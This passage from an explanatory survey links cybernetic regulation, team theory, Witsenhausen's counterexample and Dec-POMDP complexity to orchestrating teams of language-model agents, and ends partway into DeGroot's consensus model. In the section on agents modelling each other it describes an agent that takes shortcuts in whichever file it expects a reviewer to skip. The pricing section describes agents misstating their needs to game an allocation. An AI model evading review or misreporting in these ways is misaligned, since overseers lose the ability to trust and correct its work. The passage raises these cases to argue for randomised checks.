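Real orchestrators don't meet these conditions exactly. They make mistakes and often keep text they will never use. If the whole test report still fits in the orchestrator's context window, the orchestrator can wait to estimate the chance of a bug until it has a specific decision to make. The theorem is more useful as advice about summaries between agents. When nobody knows how a summary will be used, it should include probabilities as well as a verdict.

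### The internal model principle

Control engineers have their own theorem, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It applies to systems that have fixed rules and are linear, meaning that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. The disturbances and targets must follow a known kind of pattern, such as a constant or a regular wave. Francis and Wonham proved that if a controller removes the error completely in the long run, and still does so when parts of the system change slightly, it must use feedback from the quantity it regulates and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances and targets.

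Suppose the heated room from the first section now loses 1 °C through its walls every ten minutes, and the controller still corrects half the error each time. The room settles at 18 °C, where correcting half of the two-degree error exactly replaces the lost heat. Adding a fixed 1 °C to every correction would bring the room to 20 °C, but only if the leak never changed.

A better controller keeps a running total. Every ten minutes it adds a tenth of the current error to the total, and it adds the total to its usual correction. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so the room settles at 20 °C whether it loses 1 °C or 1.5 °C, and even if the heater loses a fifth of its power. When there is no error, the total stays constant, as the leak does, so the total is the controller's internal model of a constant disturbance.

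This model fails if the disturbance follows a different pattern. If the weather turns steadily colder and the leak grows by 0.1 °C every ten minutes, the total lags behind the leak and the room stays 1 °C too cold. The controller would need a second running total to track steady growth, or an oscillator to track a daily cycle.

Wonham (2018) asserts the principle for a very general class of systems, both linear and nonlinear. The principle requires more than Conant and Ashby's theorem, because the controller must contain something that can reproduce the disturbance's pattern by itself. But this is a model of the disturbance, and the controller may need very little information about the room. Virgo and colleagues write that control theory took up Conant and Ashby's idea as this principle, but they cite only the 1976 paper for this, so it remains uncertain whether the principle came from Conant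 and Ashby.

### General agents and world models

Researchers now ask whether AI agents also need a model. In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts what will happen next after each possible action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model, even if nobody built one in.

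Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities must not change over time. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, and it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most:

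√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51, and about 0.05 when n is 201. So the further ahead an agent can work, the more accurate its model must be. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error at n = 51 can be as much as about 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense even if its model contains almost no information about rare failures, which may be the ones an orchestrator most needs to predict.

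The observer recovers the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose restarting a stalled server works 70 per cent of the time. The observer asks the agent to restart it ten times and achieve either "more than k successes" or "at most k successes", and to indicate its choice with its first action. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less, and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. From this switch, the observer can infer that the agent puts the chance of success between about 65 and 74 per cent, without asking it for a probability.

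Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though a software project has far more than 20 states.

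The theorem does not apply when every goal concerns only the result of the next action. An agent can then be optimal without a world model. If such an agent restarts a server instead of waiting, its choice shows only that restarting is more likely to work, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. An orchestrator that only handles the next message may therefore need to know much less about its agents than one that plans a week's work.

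*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state of their environment. An orchestrator is closer to this case, since it mostly sees its agents' reports. But the extension holds only if the agent's goals refer to the true state. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes may not need to know the underlying world. By this reasoning, an orchestrator told to deliver working software needs to know more than one told to collect reports that all the tests passed.

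Richens and colleagues took up a question from cybernetics, whether a regulator needs a model. They knew of Conant and Ashby's theorem but did not consider it meaningful evidence of a model, so they proved a stronger result, using goals and methods from reinforcement learning rather than cybernetics.

### An orchestrator whose agents change

An orchestrator's agents can change when a supplier retrains the underlying model, when their context windows fill up, or when they respond to one another. The theorems differ in the kinds of change they allow for.

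| Theorem | What the regulator must have | Change it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | One response for each state | Slow change in how common the states are |
| Internal model principle | A copy of the disturbance's pattern | Small changes in the system, but no new pattern |
| Wentworth's repair | The probabilities of the system's states | A choice of tasks, but no change in the odds it has stored |
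| Richens and colleagues | Probabilities for the results of actions | New goals, but no new rules |

Conant and Ashby say that if a system's statistics change slowly, the regulator's model must change with them. Their theorem holds over any period in which the statistics stay roughly constant, but it does not cover how the regulator could learn the new ones in time. For instance, if an agent succeeds at 90 per cent of its jobs, an estimate of that rate from 50 jobs has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the supplier replaces the AI model the agent runs on every 50 jobs, each estimate is out of date as soon as it is complete.

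Changes in an agent's working text are easier to fit into these theorems. While the underlying model stays the same, the same text gives the same probabilities of each reply, so one can count the text as part of the agent's state. This is Ashby's remedy of widening the system's boundary. However, Richens and colleagues' theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, and the enlarged system doesn't meet this requirement because, for example, an agent that has sent an email cannot return to its state before sending it.

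An earlier theorem, published by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024, does deal with change. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose agents that write detailed reports also tend to write sound code. An orchestrator can use this pattern to decide whose work to trust without knowing why it holds. But if the developer then instructs every agent to write detailed reports, the pattern may disappear, and only an orchestrator that knew why it held could have predicted this. The theorem shows that an orchestrator needs causal knowledge to adapt, but doesn't guarantee that it will acquire that knowledge.

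*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025; final version published in a Royal Society journal in May 2026) revisits the 1970 theorem. It proposes a good regulator as a compressed world model for AI, with a further internal model that supervises the loop between regulator and system. It also argues that close matching between regulator and system breaks down when change is irregular. Its example is a sandpile that stays quiet for long periods and then collapses in avalanches of very different sizes. A regulator exposed mostly to quiet periods will be badly prepared for an avalanche.

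This warning applies to agent teams, which may also work smoothly for weeks before several agents fail together. But Alicea and colleagues offer no new theorem, and their simulations show how such disturbances arrive but don't measure how well a regulator handles them. They also describe good regulation as a one-to-one match between the regulator's states and the system's. The 1970 theorem does not require this, as shown by the orchestrator that treats two of its agent's states alike.

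*Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), a post by JOPRO, a research group where all four authors hold positions, presents the article as a reminder that AI research is rediscovering ideas that cyberneticians had already worked out. That is true of the general idea that control needs a model, but much less true of the recent proofs, which reach conclusions that Conant and Ashby's proof cannot.

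### Agents that model each other

None of these theorems deals with a system that also models its regulator. If an orchestrator and an agent predict each other, a complete prediction of the agent has to include the agent's prediction of the orchestrator, which includes the orchestrator's prediction of the agent, and so on without end.

Two agents with finite memory cannot each store a complete model of the other plus anything else. If agent A stores all of B's state and one further bit of its own, A needs at least one bit more memory than B. If B does the same with A, B needs at least one bit more than A, and both cannot be true. Partial models avoid this problem, and they may be enough, because an agent only has to predict what affects its own choices.

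Reasoning more deeply about a partner does not always help, however. Suppose two agents must choose different tasks without exchanging messages. An agent that does not think about its partner takes task 1. An agent that expects its partner to take task 1 takes task 2, and one that expects its partner to take task 2 takes task 1. Two copies of the same model will probably reason to the same depth and so choose the same task, however deep that reasoning is. A simple rule, such as giving task 1 to the agent with the lower ID number, works better because neither agent needs to predict the other.

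A rule of that kind does not work in every case. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two files, and an agent has learned in training to take a shortcut in whichever file it expects the reviewer to skip. The agent can learn any fixed rule the reviewer uses to choose a file, and the reviewer will then catch nothing. A reviewer who tosses a coin will catch half the shortcuts on average, whatever the agent predicts.

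The coin would be unnecessary complexity in Conant and Ashby's theorem because the theorem assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay the same whichever rule the regulator follows. That assumption fails once an agent can anticipate its reviewer, and the coin becomes useful. This is another reason to follow the Thoughtworks article's advice to choose at random which changes to review thoroughly.

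## Theorems on deciding and coordinating without a common view

The theorems on variety and on models concern one regulator facing one system. In a team, several agents decide at once, and each has only part of the information. Economists and control theorists worked on this problem between about 1955 and 1972.

### One goal, different information

In team theory, a team is a group whose members want the same result but hold different information. The economist Jacob Marschak published an outline of the theory in 1955, Roy Radner proved its central theorems in 1962, and their joint book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, followed in 1972. *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) traces the theory to research on management, organisations and government, so it did not come from cybernetics.

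In a team problem, the world is in some state x, with known probabilities. Member i observes yᵢ and follows a rule γᵢ that turns the observation into an action, uᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ). A single cost depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The team has to choose all its rules in advance so that the average cost, written E, is as low as possible:

minimise E[cost(x, u₁, …, uₙ)] over the rules γ₁, …, γₙ

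A developer who writes instructions for several agents before a job begins has much the same task.

Suppose two agents adjust the capacity of one pool of servers. Each sees only its own customers' demand, which is equally likely to be 6 units above or below normal, independently of the other's. The loss is the square of the total shortfall or surplus, plus the square of each agent's adjustment. The average loss is lowest, at 36, when each agent adjusts by half the deviation it sees. If the agents told each other what they saw, each would adjust by a third of the combined deviation, and the average loss would fall to 24. The exchange is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than 12 to the loss. Few other theories from the period calculate the value of a message this way.

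A set of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can lower the cost by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) compares this to a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in a game where all the players share one payoff. The best rules for the team always pass this test, but much worse rules may pass it too. Say two agents each choose a data format. The cost is 0 if both choose the new one, 4 if both choose the old one, and 10 if they differ. If both use the old format, either agent would raise the cost from 4 to 10 by switching alone, so their choices pass the test.

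Radner found conditions that rule out such traps. The cost must be a smooth, bowl-shaped (convex) function of the actions, and no member's action may affect what another member observes. A designer can then improve the rules one member at a time and reach the best set. If the cost is also quadratic and the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions, the best rules are linear, so each member multiplies its observations by constants and adds the results.

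### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed what can happen when one agent's action does affect another's observation. His problem has two agents, who want to bring a number as close to zero as possible:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁, where u₁ = γ₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ − u₂, where u₂ = γ₂(x₁ + v)

cost = E[k²u₁² + x₂²]

The first agent sees the starting number, x₀, exactly, but is penalized for any change it makes. The second agent can change the number without penalty, but sees it only with noise, v, added. Both x₀ and v are normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviations are σ and 1. The equations are linear and the objective is quadratic, so a control engineer of the time would have expected linear rules to be best.

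Researchers usually study the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first agent does nothing, the lowest total cost is 0.962, and if it cancels x₀ completely, the cost is 1. The best linear rule hardly improves on either. Witsenhausen's two-point rule moves every positive x₀ to 5 and every negative x₀ to −5. This gives the first agent a high cost, but the second can almost always tell 5 from −5 despite the noise.

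| Rule | First agent's cost | Second agent's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Witsenhausen's two-point rule | 0.4042 | less than 0.0001 | 0.4043 |
| Best rule found by Kron and colleagues | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

The last row comes from Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, who reported it as the lowest cost known at the time. Later work has hardly changed the figure. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) compared their results with earlier ones, and their lowest total was also 0.1669.

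That total came from a rule with seven levels: 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. If x₀ is 7.3, the first agent moves it to about 6.5, at a cost of 0.026. The second agent may then read 7.1, conclude that the true number is 6.5, and subtract that. The agents have no channel for messages, but the second agent learns something from the first one's action because it observes the effect and knows the rule behind it. Control theorists call this signalling. *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) describes it as the "dual role of control" and reports that the two-point rule can also beat the best linear one when the agents handle long sequences of numbers.

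Software agents can signal in the same way. Suppose a coding agent always tidies a project into one of three standard conditions, and the next agent reads only a short summary of it. The tidying takes effort, but it lets the second agent work out the project's condition from the summary. Retraining the first agent to save effort would probably remove the tidying, and the loss would appear only in the second agent's work.

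Witsenhausen's problem also has solutions that are person-by-person optimal but not optimal overall, which Radner's conditions rule out. If either agent uses a linear rule, the other's best reply is also linear. At the usual setting, two different linear pairs are person-by-person optimal, each with a cost of 0.96. One leaves x₀ almost unchanged and the other almost cancels it. Improving one agent at a time from either pair leads nowhere, and the cost stays at nearly six times the best known. Kron and colleagues also improved one agent at a time, but they started with k = 3 and gradually lowered it to 0.2, which made the result depend less on the starting point. Telsang and colleagues claim to prove that the equations for person-by-person optimality have a single solution. This cannot be right at the usual setting, because both linear pairs satisfy them.

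Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claim to have settled when linear rules are best. According to them, linear rules are always best if σ is at most 0.5. For larger σ, linear rules are best only if k exceeds a threshold, which is about 1.98 when σ is 5. They also claim that below the threshold, no finite formula built from algebra, exponentials and logarithms can describe a best rule exactly, though one may come very close. Their preprint appeared only in October 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it. Telsang and colleagues found by numerical search that linear rules are optimal at k = 1 and σ = 1, where Lu and Li's threshold is about 1.57. The two results appear to conflict, but a numerical search could easily miss a very small advantage for nonlinear rules.

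The difficulty disappears if the second agent also learns x₀. It can then work out x₁ exactly and remove it at no cost, which brings the total cost to zero. In 1972 Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved more generally that, in problems with quadratic costs and normal distributions, linear rules are best if each agent knows everything known to the agents whose actions affected its observations. This is a reason for software agents working as a team to pass on the information behind their work along with the result. The handoff in OpenAI's Agents SDK does roughly this by transferring the whole conversation, as long as it fits in the next agent's context window.

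### Hierarchies and prices

Mihajlo Mesarovic, Donald Macko and Yasuhiko Takahara studied a different arrangement in *Theory of Hierarchical, Multilevel Systems* (1970), where a coordinator directs several units that each solve part of a larger problem. They asked when the separate solutions would together form the best overall solution.

Under their interaction prediction principle, the coordinator tells each unit what to expect from the others. The units plan accordingly, and the coordinator revises its forecasts until they match what the units do. Under the interaction balance principle, each unit plans as if it could choose what it gets from the others, and the coordinator changes the units' incentives, for example through a price, until their plans are compatible.

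Suppose an orchestrator has 8 hours of testing time to divide between two agents. The first would ideally use 4 hours and the second 6, and the cost to each is the square of the difference from its ideal. The team therefore wants to minimise (x₁ − 4)² + (x₂ − 6)² with x₁ + x₂ = 8. The orchestrator announces a price p per hour, and each agent adds its payment to its own cost. The agents then request:

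x₁ = 4 − p/2 and x₂ = 6 − p/2

After each round, the orchestrator raises the price if the agents have requested too much and lowers it if they have requested too little:

new price = old price + a × (x₁ + x₂ − 8)

The price settles at 2, where the agents request 3 and 5 hours, which is the best division. The orchestrator does not need either agent's ideal to reach it. The step size, a, works like the gain of the thermostat. Each step multiplies the price's distance from 2 by 1 − a, so the price settles only if a is between 0 and 2.

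| Round | Price with a = 0.5 | Hours requested | Price with a = 2.5 | Hours requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.875 | 8.125 | −8.125 | 18.125 |

*Multi-Agent, Multi-Scale Systems with the Koopman Operator* (Bakker, 2025) compares the equations for a joint optimum with those for agents that each minimise their own cost. The two sets are almost identical, except that the equations for the joint optimum include a term for each agent's effect on the others. A price can replace that term by charging each agent for the hours it makes the others lose.

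The method relies on honest requests. If the price is only a signal and the first agent pays nothing, it can claim to want 6 hours. The price then settles at 4 and each agent gets 4 hours, which is what the first agent wanted. The second agent is 2 hours short, and the team's cost rises from 2 to 4.

Making the agents pay removes this temptation but creates another. An honest first agent bears a cost of 1 and pays 6 for its three hours, a total of 7. If it acts as if it wanted only two hours, the price falls to 0, so it gets two hours, bears a cost of 4 and pays nothing. The team's cost is again 4 instead of 2. An agent trained by reward could find this strategy by trial and error without anyone intending it. The proof that prices lead to the best division assumes that each agent treats the price as fixed, which is more reasonable with a thousand agents than with two.

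Learning can also make a safe step size unsafe. If the agents learn to respond five times as strongly to the price, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 5a. With a = 0.5 this is −1.5, so the price swings more and more widely, as in the right-hand half of the table.

The method can fail even with honest agents that do not learn, if their tasks are indivisible. Suppose two agents each need all 8 hours or none, and each would pay up to 10 for them. If the price is below 1.25 an hour, both ask for all 8 hours, and if it is above 1.25, neither asks for any. The orchestrator then has to pick one of them, as a manager does in the Contract Net.

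### Near-decomposability

An orchestrator also has to decide which agents to group together. Herbert Simon's 1962 article "The Architecture of Complexity" suggests where to draw the boundaries. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run and depends only on the overall condition of the others in the long run.

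Simon's example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles within each room. With two rooms of two cubicles each, the first room's cubicles might start at 24 and 16 °C, and both of the second room's at 12 °C. In each step, heat flow brings the two cubicles in a room closer in temperature, changing each by a quarter of the difference between them. Facing cubicles in different rooms each change by a hundredth of their difference. After five steps, the difference within the first room has shrunk from 8 degrees to 0.2, while the difference between the rooms' averages is still 7.2. From then on, predicting the first room's temperature requires only the average temperature from the second room.

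The mathematical test is a clear gap between the fast and slow rates. Here each step roughly halves the differences within a room but removes only 2 per cent of the difference between rooms. If the heat flow between rooms were twenty times as strong, each step would remove 40 per cent of that difference, and the rooms would no longer be useful units for prediction.

A designer could test a team of agents in two corresponding ways. The first is to freeze everything one group receives from another for a day and see whether the receiving group's work suffers. The second is to replace the other group's detailed reports with a short summary for several weeks and see whether the receiving group decides differently. If either change does harm, the boundary is in the wrong place or the summary leaves out something important. Counting messages is a poorer test, because one message about a renamed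 database field may matter more than a hundred routine ones.

Simon's reasoning assumes that interaction strengths stay constant. Agents that learn can change them, for instance by consulting another group's notes whenever they are stuck, so a team that passed both tests may later fail them.

Weak or slow links can also make disturbances worse before they fade. Bakker (2025), in *Time Scale Separation and Hierarchical Control with the Koopman Operator*, studied a simulated fast oscillator connected to a slow one. With feedback between them, the lower bound on a disturbance's temporary growth rose from 3.5 to 7.8. The system still eventually settled, but a team might fail before then. Bakker took the separation of fast and slow parts from a standard textbook model in control engineering, so its resemblance to Simon's idea is not evidence of Simon's influence.

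Many current agent systems have orchestrators and groups of specialists, which fit the descriptions by Simon and by Mesarovic and his colleagues. But the developers of LangGraph and AutoGen named neither when they listed their sources. Without other evidence, the resemblance doesn't show that the earlier work influenced these systems.

### Decentralised decision problems

Team theory has a better-documented route into AI through the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. In a partially observable version, the agent sees only clues about the state.

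Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the model to several agents. They had presented this work at a conference in 2000 and published a fuller version with Robert Givan in 2002. Each agent receives its own observations and follows a local policy, a rule for choosing an action based on its observations so far. The problem, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), is to find the best set of local policies for a reward that all the agents share. It is a team problem over many steps, in which actions can affect later observations, as in Witsenhausen's problem.

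The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has two actions and sees one of two things after each step. Over three steps, it needs an action for each of seven possible histories, which gives 2⁷ or 128 policies. Two such agents have 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps they have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, and over ten steps the number for one agent alone has 308 digits.

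Clever algorithms can find the best policy without trying every one, but Bernstein and colleagues proved a limit on how much such algorithms can help. The table shows how hard it is to find the best policy over a limited number of steps.

| Problem | Complexity class | What this means in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | Time grows as a power of the problem's size |
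| One agent that sees only clues | PSPACE-complete | Known exact methods take exponential time |
| Two or more agents with different clues | NEXP-complete | Exact methods probably take doubly exponential time |

The first two results were already known. The third implies that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This is stronger than the usual evidence that a problem is hard, because it does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. For three or more agents, the result holds even if their combined observations would reveal the whole state.

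The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment picks a square at random for each of two agents and takes 40 steps to tell them the positions. Each agent learns only its own square and then names a tile for it. The tiles must be identical if the squares are the same, and must match if the squares are neighbours. The agents can be sure of success only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of more than a million squares. A team task with a short description can therefore require an enormous amount of planning.

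*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. A single agent can summarize everything it has seen as probabilities for the current state and plan from those. With two agents, each must also consider what the other may have seen, and no single summary is enough for both. The paper also lists the problem with no time limit as undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough policy exists.

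These theorems concern the worst-case difficulty of finding optimal policies, so they do not show that a particular team will work badly. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes of problem, including some in which the agents pursue a goal and barely affect one another. It gives two algorithms that find optimal policies for useful classes of this kind in polynomial time, which supports Simon's advice to separate tasks where possible. It also finds that communication can improve a team's results but does not reduce the worst-case difficulty in any class it studies. Agents that could share everything they saw immediately and without penalty could plan as one agent, but agents with limited context windows cannot do that.

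The citations connect this work to team theory through control engineering. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their models already existed in control theory, and cite works including a 1987 paper by Michele Aicardi and colleagues. Telsang and colleagues list that paper among the successful applications of Marschak and Radner's theory to decentralised control. Control theorists also already knew that such problems were hard. In 1986 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that a version of Witsenhausen's problem with discrete values is NP-complete. Bernstein and colleagues relied on a later paper by the same pair for their single-agent results.

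### Training together and acting apart

Exact planning is infeasible for most teams of agents, so researchers often train them by trial and error. A common method is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulation, a program called a critic receives every agent's observations and actions and estimates how good the combination is. Each agent's policy receives only what that agent will observe after training, when the developers discard the critic and the agents act separately.

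The critic can help the agents escape from person-by-person traps. The example of the two data formats shows how, if the old format comes in two compatible versions. When an agent tries each option against a partner that chooses at random, the average penalty is 6.7 for the new format and 6 for either old version. An agent that learns only from its own averages will therefore choose an old version, and so will its partner, for a penalty of 4. A critic that receives both agents' choices can learn that there is no penalty when both choose the new format. Training methods that score each agent separately and add up the scores lose this advantage.

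Research on this kind of training draws explicitly on Dec-POMDPs. The 2018 paper "QMIX", which introduced a well-known training method, defines its task as a Dec-POMDP and cites a textbook on the subject by Frans Oliehoek and Christopher Amato. In 2025 Amato, a former doctoral student of Shlomo Zilberstein, and his colleagues applied the approach to language models that write and program together. The models share a reward for their joint result, but each works from its own prompt. There is therefore a documented line from Marschak and Radner, through control theory and Dec-POMDPs, to the training of some language-model teams.

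The theory does not guarantee that such training finds the best policies, and the complexity results still hold in 2026. Joint training also makes agents depend on particular partners, because the agents may learn to signal through their actions. In Witsenhausen's problem, a second agent trained with the two-point rule learns to act as if the number is near 5 or −5. If a developer then pairs it with a first agent trained on the seven-level rule, the first agent will often leave the number at 0. The second agent will then usually move it to about 5 or −5, at an average cost of more than 20, although each agent did well with its original partner.

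## Experiments on how teams of agents are organised

Since 2025, several research groups have given the same tasks to language-model agents organised in different ways and counted the successes. These experiments can measure how much a real team gains or loses from an arrangement, while a theorem can rule out an arrangement but can rarely be used to estimate the size of its effect. Few of the groups meant to test cybernetics, but their results bear on its claims about where to divide a task and what a correction needs to work.

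### One agent or a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and the agents in a team together got about as many steps as a single agent. Most combinations had 50 to 100 test cases, but those for software repair and command-line work had only 20, so each of those results has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

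Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, which also checks the work. The members of a decentralised team debate as equals until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some messages between workers. They did not test a blackboard, the arrangement most clearly traceable to Wiener's circle, because they thought it ill-suited to agents that write in ordinary language.

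The table gives the average percentage of cases solved.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than centralised ones on office tasks (66 per cent) and web research (35 per cent). Over all tasks and teams, the average change from a single agent was a relative loss of 0.3 per cent, but that average includes a relative gain of 81 per cent in finance and a relative loss of 70 per cent in Minecraft.

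The transcripts suggest why the results on these two tasks differed so much. In finance, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found. A single agent had to do the same searches one after another and covered less material. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the crafting to another, and told a third to check an inventory that all of them could already see. The team used up its budget on messages that the task hardly required.

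This fits Simon's advice to draw boundaries where interactions are weak, although Kim and colleagues cite neither him nor any of the cyberneticians. They also did not measure those interactions in a way that would have predicted the result. Their complexity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to reflect how far later steps depend on earlier ones, was almost the same for finance (0.41) and Minecraft (0.42). They did not conclude that finance divides more naturally until they had seen what the agents did. A stronger test would estimate how much the parts of a new task affect one another, predict which arrangement will perform best, and then run the agents to check.

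Kim and colleagues also propose that adding more agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of cases. This rule was correct for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and task in software repair and command-line work, but the statistics behind it are weaker than they claim. In their regression, the threshold corresponds to a term that combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents. That term is not significant after they correct for testing many terms at once, and they treat it as only a tendency once they allow for having just six tasks. The single agent's success rate by itself remains significant after both corrections, but this shows only that teams also do well on tasks that are easy for one agent. Decentralised teams also improved results on office tasks, even though a single agent's success rate there was already well above 45 per cent.

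Centralised teams also took more turns than single agents, averaging 27.7 against 7.2, with almost the same success rate (46.3 against 46.6 per cent). Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model processes), but they also report that the centralised team achieved less than a third as much success per thousand tokens. Both can be true only if the matched total left out some of the text, presumably the agents' messages. If so, the teams used more computing than the single agent and still did no better on average.

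Nobody has found one best team size. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the optimum for building web applications at about eight agents, the size at which each agent used the fewest tokens. However, total token use kept rising with every agent added, and a low token count does not show that the application was good.

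### Errors with and without a central checker

Kim and colleagues estimate what they call error amplification at 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents, 7.8-fold in decentralised teams, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. The first figure cannot mean that agents without a checker make 17 times as many mistakes, because a single agent already failed in more than half of the cases.

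The figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text the agents produced. They also report that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent agents, for example, failed 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 53 per cent for one agent. In the regression, the 17-fold measure had no significant effect on success once the other coordination measures were included.

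The kinds of error that remained are better evidence that a checker helps. Single agents left out information they needed at a rate of 16 to 25 per cent, independent agents at 24 per cent and centralised teams at 8 per cent. The orchestrator also reduced contradictions, but it had less effect on arithmetic slips, which fell from between 21 and 24 per cent to 18 per cent. Adding messages between workers seems to have undone part of the benefit. Coordination failures, such as two agents misunderstanding who had which task, occurred at a rate of 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones.

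These results support the old idea that a regulator needs a sensor, but they do not show that the sensor has to be an orchestrator. The independent agents exchanged no messages and nothing compared their answers, so the experiment changed two things at once. Kim and colleagues did not test a program that took a majority vote, which would have compared the answers without adding an orchestrator.

### What goes wrong inside a team

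In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) read 150 records of what agents wrote to one another while working in teams, and listed 14 kinds of failure. They then used a language model to label the failures in more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. The tasks included coding, mathematics and general assistance.

The kinds of failure fall into three groups. The first group comes from the system's design, as when an agent ignores its role or loses the earlier conversation. The second arises between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the same list to other agents, includes in this group withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. The third concerns checking, as when an agent stops too early or approves work that is wrong.

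A list like this is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kim and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.88 for the list, which is high. A language model did most of the labelling, and the blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations* reports that it agreed with people on 94 per cent of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 74 per cent, probably because most kinds of failure are absent from most records. The model's labels are therefore good, but less impressive than the 94 per cent figure suggests. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM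 Systems* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because models asked to label whole debates directly, using a different list, often recognised broad categories but did badly on detailed ones.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare agent teams to organisations that have capable members but fail because their structure is flawed. Ashby similarly said that stability belongs to the whole system. But a collection of failures cannot show that structure caused them, because a single agent can also ignore its instructions or stop too early. Testing this would require giving the same tasks to single agents and seeing which failures disappear.

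The list is more useful for deciding where to put sensors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each of the three groups to a place for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test of whether the joint result is finished.

### DeGroot's model of agreement

Agents in a team often check one another by comparing opinions. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of how such a group reaches agreement. Each member gives a weight to every member's opinion, including its own, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, all members replace their estimates with the weighted average:

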